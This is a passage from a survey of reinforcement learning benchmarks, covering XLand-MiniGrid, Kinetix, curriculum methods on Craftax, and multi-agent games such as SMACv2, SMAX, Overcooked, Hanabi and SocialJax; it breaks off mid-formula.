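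DeepMind did not release XLand, and few laboratories would have had the compute to use it. Training AdA, DeepMind's later XLand agent, took five weeks. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore rebuilt the idea as a grid world in JAX, with 70 objects in seven shapes and ten colours. Each task combines a goal with a set of production rules. A *goal* is a condition that the program checks, such as the agent holding a certain object or two objects being next to each other. A *production rule* replaces objects with a new one when its condition holds.

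One of their example tasks goes like this:

1. The grid contains a blue pyramid, a purple square, a green circle and a yellow circle.
2. The agent picks up the pyramid and puts it down next to the purple square. A production rule turns the two into a red circle.
3. The agent carries the red circle to the green circle and puts it down there, which meets the goal.

The task also contains a trap. If the purple square ends up next to the yellow circle, a different rule uses up the square, and the agent can no longer make a red circle.

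The agent sees only a small window around itself and doesn't know the goal or the rules. It plays the same task several times in a row, with the objects in new positions each time, and its memory carries over from one *trial* to the next. A good agent experiments in the first trials and then goes straight to the solution. Training agents to adapt quickly to new tasks in this way is called *meta-learning*.

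The program generates a task backwards from a random goal. It draws a rule that produces each object the goal needs, then rules that produce the inputs of those rules, and so on. This tree of rules determines which objects lie on the grid at the start. Finally, the program adds *distractors*, which are either useless objects or rules that, like the one for the yellow circle, waste something the agent needs. Nikulin and colleagues published four sets of tasks.

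| Set | Depth of the rule tree | Distractor rules | Distractor objects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | none | 3 | 1 million |
| Small | 1 | up to 2 | 2 | 1 million |
| Medium | 2 | up to 3 | 2 | 1 million or 3 million |
| High | 3 | up to 4 | 1 | 1 million or 3 million |

Nikulin and colleagues trained PPO agents with memory on these sets and tested them for 25 trials on each of 4,096 tasks. The agents remained far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile, the score they exceeded on four fifths of the tasks. Nikulin and colleagues recommend reporting that figure because easy tasks dominate the average. On the High set, the agents were still far from the best possible score after a trillion environment steps, a thousand times the Craftax budget.

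When the team left some types of goal out of training, the agents did much worse on them, even in the Trivial set. In another experiment, the agents received a description of the goal and the rules and trained on 65,536 Medium tasks. They learned to solve simple new tasks, but their score at the 20th percentile was still close to zero. The agents therefore had trouble using the rules as well as discovering them.

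Later studies rarely use the full sets. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested agents on the first 1,000 of the Medium set's one million tasks, and *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 60 tasks on a nine-by-nine grid. Bornemann and colleagues' system invented skills that did well on XLand-MiniGrid, but it had access to the source code, so it could skip most of the discovery that the hidden rules were meant to test.

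### One goal and many machines

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) keeps the goal the same and changes the body that the agent controls. Its 2D physics engine, written in JAX, has only four components: circles, convex polygons, joints (some with motors) and thrusters. In every scene, the agent controls all the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one. Success gives a reward of 1. If the green shape touches a red one, the agent loses 1 point and the episode ends. The agent also gets a small reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together.

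These parts are enough to build a walking robot, a pinball table, a lunar lander or a car that has to jump a gap. A generator assembles random scenes in three sizes, from small ones with at most one joint and one thruster to large ones with up to six joints and two thrusters. It discards scenes where the agent succeeds by doing nothing. Many of the remaining scenes are impossible to solve, and there is no way to tell which without a lot of computation.

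Matthews and colleagues trained general agents for five billion steps on generated scenes, then tested them on 74 handmade scenes the agents had not seen in training. The agents solved most of the small scenes without further training and some of the medium ones, but they improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. The team also tested whether an agent could steer an unfamiliar body towards a target. It did very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, somewhat less well with a snake, and noticeably worse with randomly assembled bodies.

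Next, the team trained the general agent further on each large handmade scene separately and compared it with agents trained from scratch. The general agent usually learned faster. It also learned to control harder versions of two standard walking and hopping robots, which the agents trained from scratch could not do consistently. However, it learned more slowly in one scene with a thruster and large obstacles.

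The most striking case is Car-Ramp, where a car must first drive away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. This is a deceptive problem in Lehman and Stanley's sense. PPO never reached the target in a billion steps of training on this scene alone. The general agent reached it in about 5% of attempts without any training on the scene, and succeeded reliably after a little more training. Matthews and colleagues saw this pattern in only 2 of the 74 scenes, and the Car-Ramp result relies on a single pre-trained agent. The result therefore shows that broad training can solve a problem on which direct training fails, but not that it often does.

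*DeepPHY* (2025) tested vision-language models on Kinetix scenes, with the models choosing actions from images and text. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on more than 60% of small scenes and fewer than 15% of large ones. That model is now well out of date, but its scores fell with scene size much as the trained agents' scores did. A 2026 experiment on continual learning, described below, used Kinetix to test whether more training tasks always help.

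### Where other collections fit

MiniHack offers small tasks in a complicated world. Samvelyan and his co-workers built it on NetHack and kept the game's rules. Researchers define levels in a description language and choose what earns a reward. In a few lines, they can create a level with two random rivers of lava, water or ice and some monsters. The ready-made tasks cover navigation and particular skills, and some come from other benchmarks.

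NAVIX reimplements MiniGrid's small navigation and memory tasks in JAX. Jumanji, also in JAX, contains puzzles such as Sudoku and graph colouring. Octax runs puzzle, action and strategy games written for CHIP-8, a simple game system from the 1970s.

JAXtari, the JAX collection of Atari games, includes more than 45 games. Delfosse and colleagues recommend testing on 15 of them, including shooters, mazes, racing games and Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are sparse. As in the originals, each game usually starts the same way. But researchers can change the rules after training to test whether an agent has learned the game or only a shortcut. For instance, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty. When Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on such altered games, scores usually fell and rarely rose.

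| Environment | Levels | Kinds of task | Rules | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax | New maps in every episode | One list of achievements | Fixed, except for potions | Exploration, memory, survival, planning |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Fixed rooms, objects in random places | 14 types of goal | Different in each task | Experimenting, memory |
| Kinetix | Tens of millions of scenes | One goal | One physics, many bodies | Motor control, physical reasoning |
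| MiniHack | Generated or handwritten | Many small tasks | NetHack's | Navigation, use of items |
| NAVIX | Small generated rooms | MiniGrid's tasks | Fixed | Navigation, memory |
| Jumanji | Generated puzzles | Many separate puzzles | Fixed for each puzzle | Combinatorial planning |
| Octax | Usually the same game each time | A set of arcade games | Fixed for each game | Reactions, planning from images |
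| JAXtari | Usually the same game each time | More than 45 Atari games | Fixed in training, easy to change for tests | Reactions, planning, exploration |

### Choosing which levels to train on

A generator can produce far more levels than an agent can use, and some of them teach nothing. Unsupervised environment design (UED) leaves the choice of levels to a second algorithm, the *teacher*. If the teacher simply looked for levels with the lowest scores, it would pick impossible ones. Most methods therefore look for high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level $\lambda$ and the return of the agent's policy $\pi$:

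$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V_\lambda(\pi')-V_\lambda(\pi)$$

Here $V_\lambda(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ on that level. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because no policy could do better, and on a level the agent has mastered. In theory, if the teacher and the agent reach a point where neither can improve against the other, the agent's worst regret on any level is as small as possible.

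Nobody knows the best possible return on a complicated level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that the methods therefore need to approximate regret, and it proposes a new way to do so. MaxMC, a common older approximation, replaces the best possible return with the highest one the agent has achieved on that level so far.

The standard methods differ in where the levels come from and which of them the agent learns from:

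- *Domain randomisation* (DR) draws levels at random from the generator and trains on all of them. It has no real teacher and serves as the baseline.
- *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of useful levels. At each round it makes a random choice. Either the agent plays new random levels, and those with high estimated regret go into the store, or it trains on levels from the store. In its plain form, the agent learns in both cases.
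- *Robust PLR* uses new random levels only to estimate their regret. The agent learns only from the store, which gives better theoretical guarantees.
- *ACCEL* also makes small changes to stored levels and keeps the changed versions that have high regret. Levels can thus become more complicated over time.

PLR does not always replay the level with the highest regret. In the version that Mitsides and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing stored level $i$ is

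$$P(\lambda_i)=(1-\tau)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j(1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}+\tau\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j(c-C_j)}$$

The level with the highest score has rank 1. The first term favours high-ranking levels, more strongly when $\beta$ is small. The second favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, since their scores may be out of date. Here $c$ is a running count and $C_i$ is its value when the agent last trained on level $i$. The fraction $\tau$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\beta$ at 1 and 8,000 stored levels, the first term gives the top level about 10% of its draws and the tenth level about 1%.

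#### The Craftax experiment

Matthews and colleagues compared these methods on Craftax. They trained each for a billion steps in ten independent runs and tested the agents on the same 20 ordinary levels. They tried ACCEL with three ways of editing the surface world: adding noise to the numbers that generate the terrain, swapping any two cells, and swapping only cells that could plausibly replace each other, such as stone and ore.

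Plain PLR did best and was the only method significantly better than training on random levels (domain randomization, or DR). Robust PLR, which had beaten plain PLR in earlier maze experiments, did about as well as DR, or at best slightly better. ACCEL with noise or plausible swaps also did about as well as DR, and ACCEL with unrestricted swaps did worst.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, nearly all Craftax worlds are playable, whereas randomly generated mazes can have no solution. Training on random worlds therefore does little harm, while robust PLR spends part of its step budget on worlds it does not learn from, and so updates the network less often. Second, the test levels came from the ordinary generator, and UED usually helps most on levels of a different kind from the training levels.

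The edited levels were also easier. With unrestricted swaps, agents found a diamond in more than 30% of episodes on stored levels but in only 7% on ordinary ones. Testing agents only on the levels the teacher selected would therefore have overstated their performance on ordinary levels.

#### Testing the explanations

Maze results support the point about unfamiliar test levels. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on fixed, difficult mazes. On one with sixteen rooms and few doors, DR solved 42% of attempts, PLR 61%, ACCEL 28%, and the paper's own method, PATH, 87%. On a nine-room maze with few doors, DR solved 58%, PLR 99%, ACCEL 88%, and PATH 100%. These are averages of only five runs, with standard errors of up to 19 percentage points, so the ranking of PLR and ACCEL is uncertain.

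Kinetix fits the explanations less well. Its generator makes many impossible scenes and its test scenes are handmade, so both explanations predict that PLR should help. Matthews and colleagues found that neither PLR nor ACCEL did significantly better than DR there. What did help was sampling for learnability (SFL), which scores a level by

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on it. A level the agent always or never solves scores 0, and one it solves half the time scores 0.25. The agent regularly tries 12,288 random scenes and then trains partly on the 1,024 with the highest scores. SFL beat random scenes in all three sizes. On large scenes, DR did worse than random actions.

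The method for estimating regret may therefore be part of the problem. Mitsides and colleagues cite earlier work in which MaxMC agreed poorly with learnability. But learnability can also mislead when success on a level depends partly on luck. The success rate can then stay near one half forever, and the agent keeps practising without learning anything, as in the noisy-TV problem. SFL strictly requires deterministic games that end in either success or failure, whereas Craftax involves a lot of chance and has many partial rewards.

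Mitsides and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Craftax, with two billion steps, eight training seeds and 1,024 test worlds. All agents used PPO with a transformer memory. The best ordinary method used no teacher and started every episode in a new world. It averaged 41.6 of 226 points, more than DR, PLR or SFL. The agent, budget and protocol all differ from those behind the 2024 result, so this does not directly contradict it, but PLR's advantage on Craftax evidently depends on the set-up.

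Mitsides and colleagues suggest this is because, in Craftax, these methods choose only the world seed, which determines the terrain. Choosing a map with more trees does not teach an agent to make armour before it goes underground. The methods cannot change what the agent has to learn first, because the game's recipes and ladders are the same in every world.

Their own method, DiCode, changes the conditions as well as the map. A language model writes new levels as programs, which can give the player better starting equipment, weaken enemies, change how ladders unlock or set a particular goal. DiCode starts from a level that the agent solves at least half the time and prompts the model for a variation suited to the agent's current abilities. For example, once agents could make iron armour with a workstation and materials already provided, the model removed some of that help. One fifth of the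 training steps always go to the ordinary game.

DiCode averaged 48.6 points. Its agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best other method, and entered the Gnomish Mines in 32%, compared with 9%. When the language model could set only the goal of a level and not its contents, the average fell to 42.8. When the model received no information about the agent's progress, it fell to 41.1, no better than training without a teacher. The full score therefore depended on both the wider choice of levels and the feedback.

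A curriculum may not need a language model. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) proposes one for Craftax that uses neither a language model nor action masks. For comparison, it cites a score from the game's repository, 20.6% of the maximum reward after four billion steps. DiCode's 48.6 points are 21.5% of the maximum, reached in half as many steps.

### Counting tasks and counting skills

Benchmarks often advertise how many tasks they have, but those tasks may differ only slightly. XLand-MiniGrid's Trivial set contains a million tasks and no production rules. The goal "put object A next to object B" has 4,830 versions if A can be any of the 70 objects and B any other. Each version can be combined with about 50,000 sets of three distractor objects. That is more than enough for a million tasks in which the agent only has to find out which object belongs where and carry it there. Eight of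 the 14 goal types only add a direction, such as "one cell above".

However, tasks that look alike to a person may not be alike to a neural network. The agents had trouble with goal types left out of their training, even in the Trivial set. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to vary them separately and test whether what the agents learned transfers.

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, did this in Banyan, a grid world with crafting recipes. A recipe is a tree, as in XLand-MiniGrid, but the rules for combining objects stay the same across tasks. Tasks can vary in the layout of the map, the objects in the recipe, and the shape of the recipe, which determines the order of the steps. The team trained agents on one set of tasks and then on a second, and measured how far success dropped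 at the change.

More variety of any kind made the drop smaller. Agents that had seen many recipe shapes also learned much better overall, and training on the second set improved their performance on the first. More layouts or objects had no visible effect of this kind. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can use the same order of steps with new objects or in a new room, whereas a new recipe shape requires a new order. In this experiment, then, adding a thousand layouts would increase the number of tasks as much as adding a thousand recipe shapes, but would teach the agent less.

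More variety was not always better, either. In a second experiment, agents trained on ten sets of tasks in turn. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe shapes in each set, their success rate after training on a set rose from 69% for the first to 94% for the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 79% for the third set to 81% for the tenth, though these agents' success on the first set improved from 77% to 93% without further practice on it. They kept learning what the sets had in common, but hardly improved on what was new in each one. Larger networks, a transformer memory and three methods designed for continual learning did not fix this, and the same pattern appeared in Kinetix with randomly generated scenes. Most of these runs used only three training seeds, and the team changed one component at a time, so a combination of remedies might still work.

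Testing an agent on unfamiliar kinds of task measures its range more directly than counting its training tasks. Kinetix does this with 74 handmade scenes, and the original XLand with 30 handmade tasks. Such tests can still only measure the abilities that the environment requires. An agent could solve every Kinetix scene without memory, because it always sees the whole scene. XLand-MiniGrid tasks never require an agent to find food or survive a fight, and they all take far fewer steps than the tens of thousands in a successful game of Craftax.

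## Multi-agent benchmarks with short episodes

Craftax, XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix have only one agent, so mastering them doesn't show that an agent can work in a team. Craftax-Coop, Alem and Neural MMO put several agents into one large world, but most research on teamwork uses much smaller games, such as a skirmish between two squads or a round of cards, which usually end within a few hundred steps. These games need little compute, and each concentrates on one kind of teamwork. In several of them, however, agents have scored well without learning the skill the game was meant to test.

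### One reward for the whole team

Researchers usually model a cooperative game as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). Each agent has its own observations, and the agents' actions together determine the next state of the world and a single reward, which the whole team shares. The agents need policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^1_t,\dots,a^n_t)\Big],\qquad a^i_t\sim\pi^i(\cdot\mid\tau^i_t)$$

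where $s_t$ is the state and $\tau^i_t$ is everything agent $i$ has itself seen and done so far. To play perfectly, an agent would have to work out the hidden state and also what its teammates have seen and are about to do. In general, no algorithm can do this efficiently. The problem is NEXP-complete, so the worst cases need exponential time.

Learning from a shared reward also creates a *credit assignment* problem. If one cook delivers a soup while the other walks in circles, both receive the reward, and the second may learn to keep walking in circles.

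Most methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE), in which the algorithm can use all information while training in a simulator, but each agent then acts only on its own observations. The two usual baselines are forms of PPO. In IPPO, each agent learns independently and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In MAPPO, the value estimate uses all agents' information during training, while each policy uses only its own agent's observations.

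*Value decomposition* applies CTDE to Q-learning. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) estimate the team's return as a sum of individual estimates:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i Q_i(\tau^i,a^i)$$

If every agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$, the sum of the $Q_i$ is also at its highest, so the agents can choose their actions without communicating. QMIX replaces the sum with a network whose output never falls when one $Q_i$ rises. This preserves the property and allows more complicated combinations of the $Q_i$.

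Some tasks do not fit either form. Suppose a team earns a point only if exactly one of two agents goes to the stove. A sum would have to satisfy $Q_1(\text{go})+Q_2(\text{stay})=1$, $Q_1(\text{stay})+Q_2(\text{go})=1$, $Q_1(\text{go})+Q_2(\text{go})=0$ and $Q_1(\text{stay})+Q_2(\text{stay})=0$. This is impossible, because the first two equations add up to 2 and the last two add up to 0, although both totals contain the same four terms. QMIX also fails here, because whether agent 1 should go depends on what agent 2 does.

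### What the established benchmarks isolate

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one soldier in the video game StarCraft II, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in program. Its 14 maps reward tactics such as *focus fire*, where the whole team attacks one enemy at a time, and *kiting*, where soldiers lure enemies into a chase while staying out of reach. On one map, six soldiers have to block a corridor against 24 attackers.

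Hanabi tests reasoning about hidden information. It is a card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The team must play its cards in the right order, and players can help each other only through a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Good players agree on conventions that let a hint convey more than its literal meaning.

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait for it to cook. Both see the whole kitchen, so the hard part is dividing the work, passing things across counters and not blocking each other.

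Melting Pot, from DeepMind, is a collection of games about *social dilemmas*, in which individual and group interests conflict. In Clean Up, agents score by eating apples, but apples grow only while somebody cleans the river, and cleaning gives no reward. Each agent has its own reward, so these games are not Dec-POMDPs. Melting Pot also tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

Tessera and colleagues, who built Alem, order three of these benchmarks by the time between one agent's action and the teammate's action that depends on it. Focus fire in SMAC requires several agents to act at almost the same moment, a handover in Overcooked links actions a few steps apart, and cleaning the river in Clean Up benefits other agents much later.

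### Rebuilding the games in JAX

*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) rewrites many of these games in JAX. The library contains Hanabi, Overcooked, the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE, simple 2D tasks in which dots move and send messages) and MABrax, in which several agents each control some joints of one robot. It also introduces SMAX, a StarCraft-like game, and STORM, a grid version of dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma.

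An earlier review of 75 papers on multi-agent learning found that half tested on a single environment and another 30% on two. Rutherford and colleagues hoped that faster simulators would make broader tests practical. They measured the gain in steps per second using random actions on one A100.

| Game | Original, one copy | JAX, one copy | JAX, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (Simple Spread) | 83,000 | 5,500 | 40 million |
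| Hanabi | 2,100 | 1,400 | 5 million |
| Overcooked | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17 million |
| StarCraft, 5 against 5 | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | 27 | 150 | 190,000 |

A single copy of MPE or Hanabi runs slower in JAX than in the original, so the speedup for these two comes entirely from vectorisation. Training sped up less than simulation did. It was up to 31 times faster in SMAX than in SMAC, and up to 14 times faster in the JAX version of MPE than in the original. One PPO run took about a minute in Overcooked, ten minutes in SMAX and seven and a half hours in Hanabi.

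Scores carry over from the original games to the new versions only in some cases. Replaying 10,000 recorded action sequences from the original Hanabi program in the new version produced the same states and returns. In MPE, observations and rewards matched to within 0.0001 over 1,000 random episodes. But MABrax uses a different physics engine from the simulated robot tasks it imitates, and SMAX is deliberately a different game from SMAC.

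SMAX does without StarCraft altogether. Its soldiers are discs on a plane, with StarCraft's sight and attack ranges. It omits a few unit types with special abilities, and also the slow healing and rechargeable shields that some StarCraft units have. Three changes affect what a score means:

- *The enemy.* SMAC's enemy walks to a fixed point and attacks whatever it meets. SMAX's enemy searches for the agents using only what its own soldiers can see. Agents that copied its script exactly would therefore win about half their battles when the teams are equal, and a lower win rate shows that they failed to learn. This does not hold on maps where the enemy has more soldiers.
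- *The reward.* Half of the return always comes from damage and half from winning. On SMAC's largest map, a random policy already collects about 10 of 20 points, because nearly all the reward there is for damage.
- *Self-play.* Learning agents can control both sides, which takes considerable engineering in SMAC.

### Winning battles without looking at the enemy

By 2022 the best algorithms won almost every battle on most SMAC maps. To check what those wins required, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022, *SMACv2*) trained QMIX and MAPPO agents that could see only their own ID and the number of steps since the battle began. Such *open-loop* policies can only play back a sequence of moves. The algorithms could still use the full state during training, as CTDE allows.

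On four maps, the blind MAPPO agents won as often as agents with normal observations. On several others they won less often, but still won a good share of their battles. Counting both algorithms, blind agents failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. Blind agents could do well because every battle on a SMAC map starts with the same soldiers in the same places, and little happens by chance afterwards. Go-Explore could memorise its way through Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

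In another test, Ellis and colleagues hid all information about the soldiers and tried to predict QMIX's estimates of the team's return from the step number alone. The error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%.

SMACv2 therefore randomizes the soldier types and starting positions in each battle, placing the teams either as mirror images of each other or with the agents surrounded. It also gives each type its true sight and attack range. Blind agents did not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. After 10 million steps, QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles against equal teams and very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies, but these results come from only three training seeds.

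#### Hiding something that matters

Randomness forces agents to use their observations, but not to rely on each other. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* only if one agent sees something that matters to a teammate's choice but that the teammate can neither see nor infer. In SMAC, units see farther than they can shoot and start close together, so teammates mostly see the same things.

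SMACv2 has an optional, harder version that limits which agents can see each enemy. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it, and each teammate has a chance $p$ of being able to see it at all during that battle. At the recommended setting of $p=0$, only the first agent ever sees that enemy. This version also removes the mask of possible actions, because a mask that permits an attack would reveal that an enemy is in range, which the test is meant to hide. In Craftax, by contrast, a mask supplies rules that the agent could have learned. With $p=1$, agents came close to solving some of these maps, while with $p=0$ they struggled to win even a modest share of battles.

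The rebuilt games also changed which algorithm looked best. On SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, and that MAPPO and IPPO were almost identical. On SMAX, Rutherford and colleagues found that both PPO methods beat Q-learning and that MAPPO was clearly better than IPPO. The simulators and training code differ, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold in general.

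### Do cooperative games need memory or coordination?

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues extended this kind of check to 37 scenarios from MPE, SMAX, Overcooked, OvercookedV2 (a 2025 redesign), Hanabi and MaBrax. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory, using ten training seeds and the original interaction budgets, then examined the trained agents with six measures.

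The first is the difference in score between agents with a recurrent network and agents without memory. The other five use the mutual information $\mathbb{I}(X;Y\mid Z)$, which measures how much $X$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $Z$. It is zero if $X$ reveals nothing more. In the table, $O$ is an agent's current observation, $A$ its action, $H$ its memory and $\tau$ its past observations and actions. The superscripts $i$ and $j$ stand for two teammates.

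| Measure | Definition | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Observation–action relevance | $\mathbb{I}(O^i_t;A^i_t)$ | The agent reacts to what it sees now |
| History–action relevance | $\mathbb{I}(H^i_t;A^i_t\mid O^i_t)$ | The past also affects its choice |
| Private information flow | $\mathbb{I}(\tau^i_{t-1},O^i_t;A^j_t\mid\tau^j_{t-1},O^j_t)$ | What $i$ knows helps predict what $j$ does, beyond what $j$ knows |
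| Action–action coupling | $\mathbb{I}(A^i_t;A^j_t\mid O^i_t,O^j_t)$ | The two coordinate within a single step |
| Directed action information | $\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb{I}(\tau^i_{t-1};A^j_t\mid\tau^j_{t-1})$ | $i$'s past behaviour helps predict $j$'s next action |

Estimates of mutual information are rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated quantities, so the team shuffled each agent's actions within every episode to destroy any real connection. They counted a measure as present only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data. Memory counted as useful only if it also raised scores significantly. The next table gives the number of scenarios that passed.

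| Benchmark (scenarios) | Memory is useful | Private information flow | Coordination within a step | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, maps from SMAC (9) | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, maps like SMACv2 (3) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (5) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked (5) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 (11) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
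| All (37) | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

In all 37 scenarios, the agents' actions depended on the past, but memory improved the score in only 16. MPE, the simplest suite, was the only one in which every scenario passed every test. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on popular benchmarks often does not require the reasoning that makes Dec-POMDPs hard.

The coordination tests are lenient. A scenario passed if any agent under any training method exceeded the average of shuffled data, which unrelated quantities would do about half the time by chance. The count of 30 scenarios with coordination over time is therefore probably too high. The memory test was much stricter, which accounts for part of the gap between 37 and 16.

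The measures also describe the trained agents, not the games themselves, as Tessera and colleagues stress. In the Hanabi row, for example, the agents failed three of the four tests, even though playing Hanabi well requires considering what the other players know. Memory may have helped little because the standard observation already lists the hints each card has received. A better algorithm might use memory where IPPO and MAPPO did not.

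SMAX's perfect score for memory does not show that agents used their memory to keep track of hidden enemies. A recurrent network can also count steps, and in SMAC knowing the step number was often enough to win.

The MPE tasks show what forces agents to depend on each other. In one, a speaker that cannot move knows which landmark is the target and has to guide a listener to it through a narrow message channel. Memory helped most in this task, and the speaker's past strongly predicted the listener's moves. In another, two agents can tell each other their goals at every step through a much wider channel, and they mostly reacted to what they currently saw.

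### Partners who have never met

Agents that train together can learn arbitrary conventions, such as always passing on the left, that fail with other partners. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of working with a partner not seen in training. Researchers usually measure it by *cross-play*, pairing agents from separate training runs, and compare the result with *self-play*, where an agent plays with a copy of itself.

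Overcooked became one of the most popular tests of coordination with unfamiliar partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that failures there came mostly from partners leading each other into situations they had not seen in training, rather than from a deeper coordination problem. Their new version gives the cooks different information and adds randomness, so seeing every possible situation in training is no longer enough. Some kitchens also require the cooks to work out a shared signal while they play.

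Learned agents did badly on it, but policies written as programs have since outperformed them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the rules of the game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The agents had no access to the simulator's source code and could test their programs only in self-play. The table compares these programs with two published methods on two of the six kitchens. Each cell gives the average return in self-play, then in cross-play.

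| Player | Kitchen with hidden information | Kitchen that needs a new signal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 154 / −55 | 194 / −30 |
| Trained with a varied population of partners | 64 / 46 | 95 / 23 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 214 / 177 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 231 / 218 |

The programs had the best cross-play on all six kitchens. They also worked well with programs written by other models, and in two new kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed. The coding agents share much of what they learned in pretraining, which may help separate runs reach the same ideas. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens.

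Programs do less well in Hanabi. IPPO scores 24.5 with a copy of itself but only 15.6 with an agent from another run. A version of IPPO with a larger entropy bonus scores 24.4 in both cases, while the best programs score about 20. But the trained agents score at most 5.6 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Claude Fable 5.1's program scored 14.9 with the bot, and 20.3 when the model could read the conventions before writing it.

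Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network through self-play, with an extra penalty for departing from the program's choices. Their best version scored 24.3 when paired with a copy of itself and 22.0 when paired with the bot, while the bot scores 21.1 when paired with itself. Nobody has yet tested these players with people.

### Social dilemmas with fixed rules

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rewrites nine dilemmas in JAX, mostly from Melting Pot. In each, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but an individual can gain by defecting when few others cooperate (*fear*) or when most do (*greed*). To test which applies, Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained to maximize the group's reward with agents trained to maximize their own, then compared their rewards. Greed appeared in Clean Up, where once three agents clean, the others do better by eating. Fear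 appeared in several games with shared apple trees, including an open orchard where one selfish agent ruined the harvest by eating the last apple on a patch, so nothing grew back.

The most informative experiment varied how much agents shared. Each agent $i$ kept a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the other $n-1$:

$$U_i=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The table shows the average return for different weights on another agent's reward relative to each agent's own. At a weight of 1, all agents receive the same reward, as in a Dec-POMDP.

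| Weight on others' rewards | Clean Up | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 299 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 342 |
| 1 | 970 | 505 |

In Clean Up, selfish agents never got any apples, and partial sharing worked better than full sharing, although the results varied a good deal between runs. Guo and colleagues think full sharing did worse because of credit assignment, since an agent cannot easily tell which rewards it caused. In Gift Refinement, agents hand each other tokens that then become more valuable. Agents had a strong incentive to keep the gains, and only full sharing overcame it.

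A billion steps of SocialJax's simplest game take under three hours, compared with about 150 hours for the faster of two standard Melting Pot training set-ups on the same machine. SocialJax's main scores come from groups of agents that trained together, so they don't measure how agents perform with unfamiliar partners, which Melting Pot tests.

### Social dilemmas with hidden rules

In SocialJax the rules never change. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) generates new rules for Clean Up and the orchard game and hides them from the players. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps on one map, and the rules stay the same between trials, as in XLand-MiniGrid.

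In OpenCleanup, agents pick up tools at stations. Two tools in a particular order make 16 possible pairs, of which seven clean some kind of waste and nine do nothing. Assigning seven effects to 16 pairs gives

$$16\times15\times\dots\times10=57{,}657{,}600$$

possible rule sets. In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. For each colour, the rules set which stage pays most and which lets the tree recover fastest, which makes $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, combinations. This is bounded open-endedness, and the numbers overstate the variety. Every rule set in OpenCleanup is a different labelling of the same puzzle, and an agent that searches the 16 pairs systematically can solve all of them.

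The players were eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and several open models. Each team had five copies of one model and played three episodes of each game. The agents could not talk to each other, and each was told that only its own apples counted. Between trials, each agent kept a record of the rules it had discovered and a short list of its own lessons.

Finding the rules helped a great deal at first. In the first trial of OpenCleanup, most models spent a quarter to a third of their steps trying out tools. In later trials they spent almost none, and nearly all of them scored more in the second trial than in the first. After that, several teams got worse. Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning by

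$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

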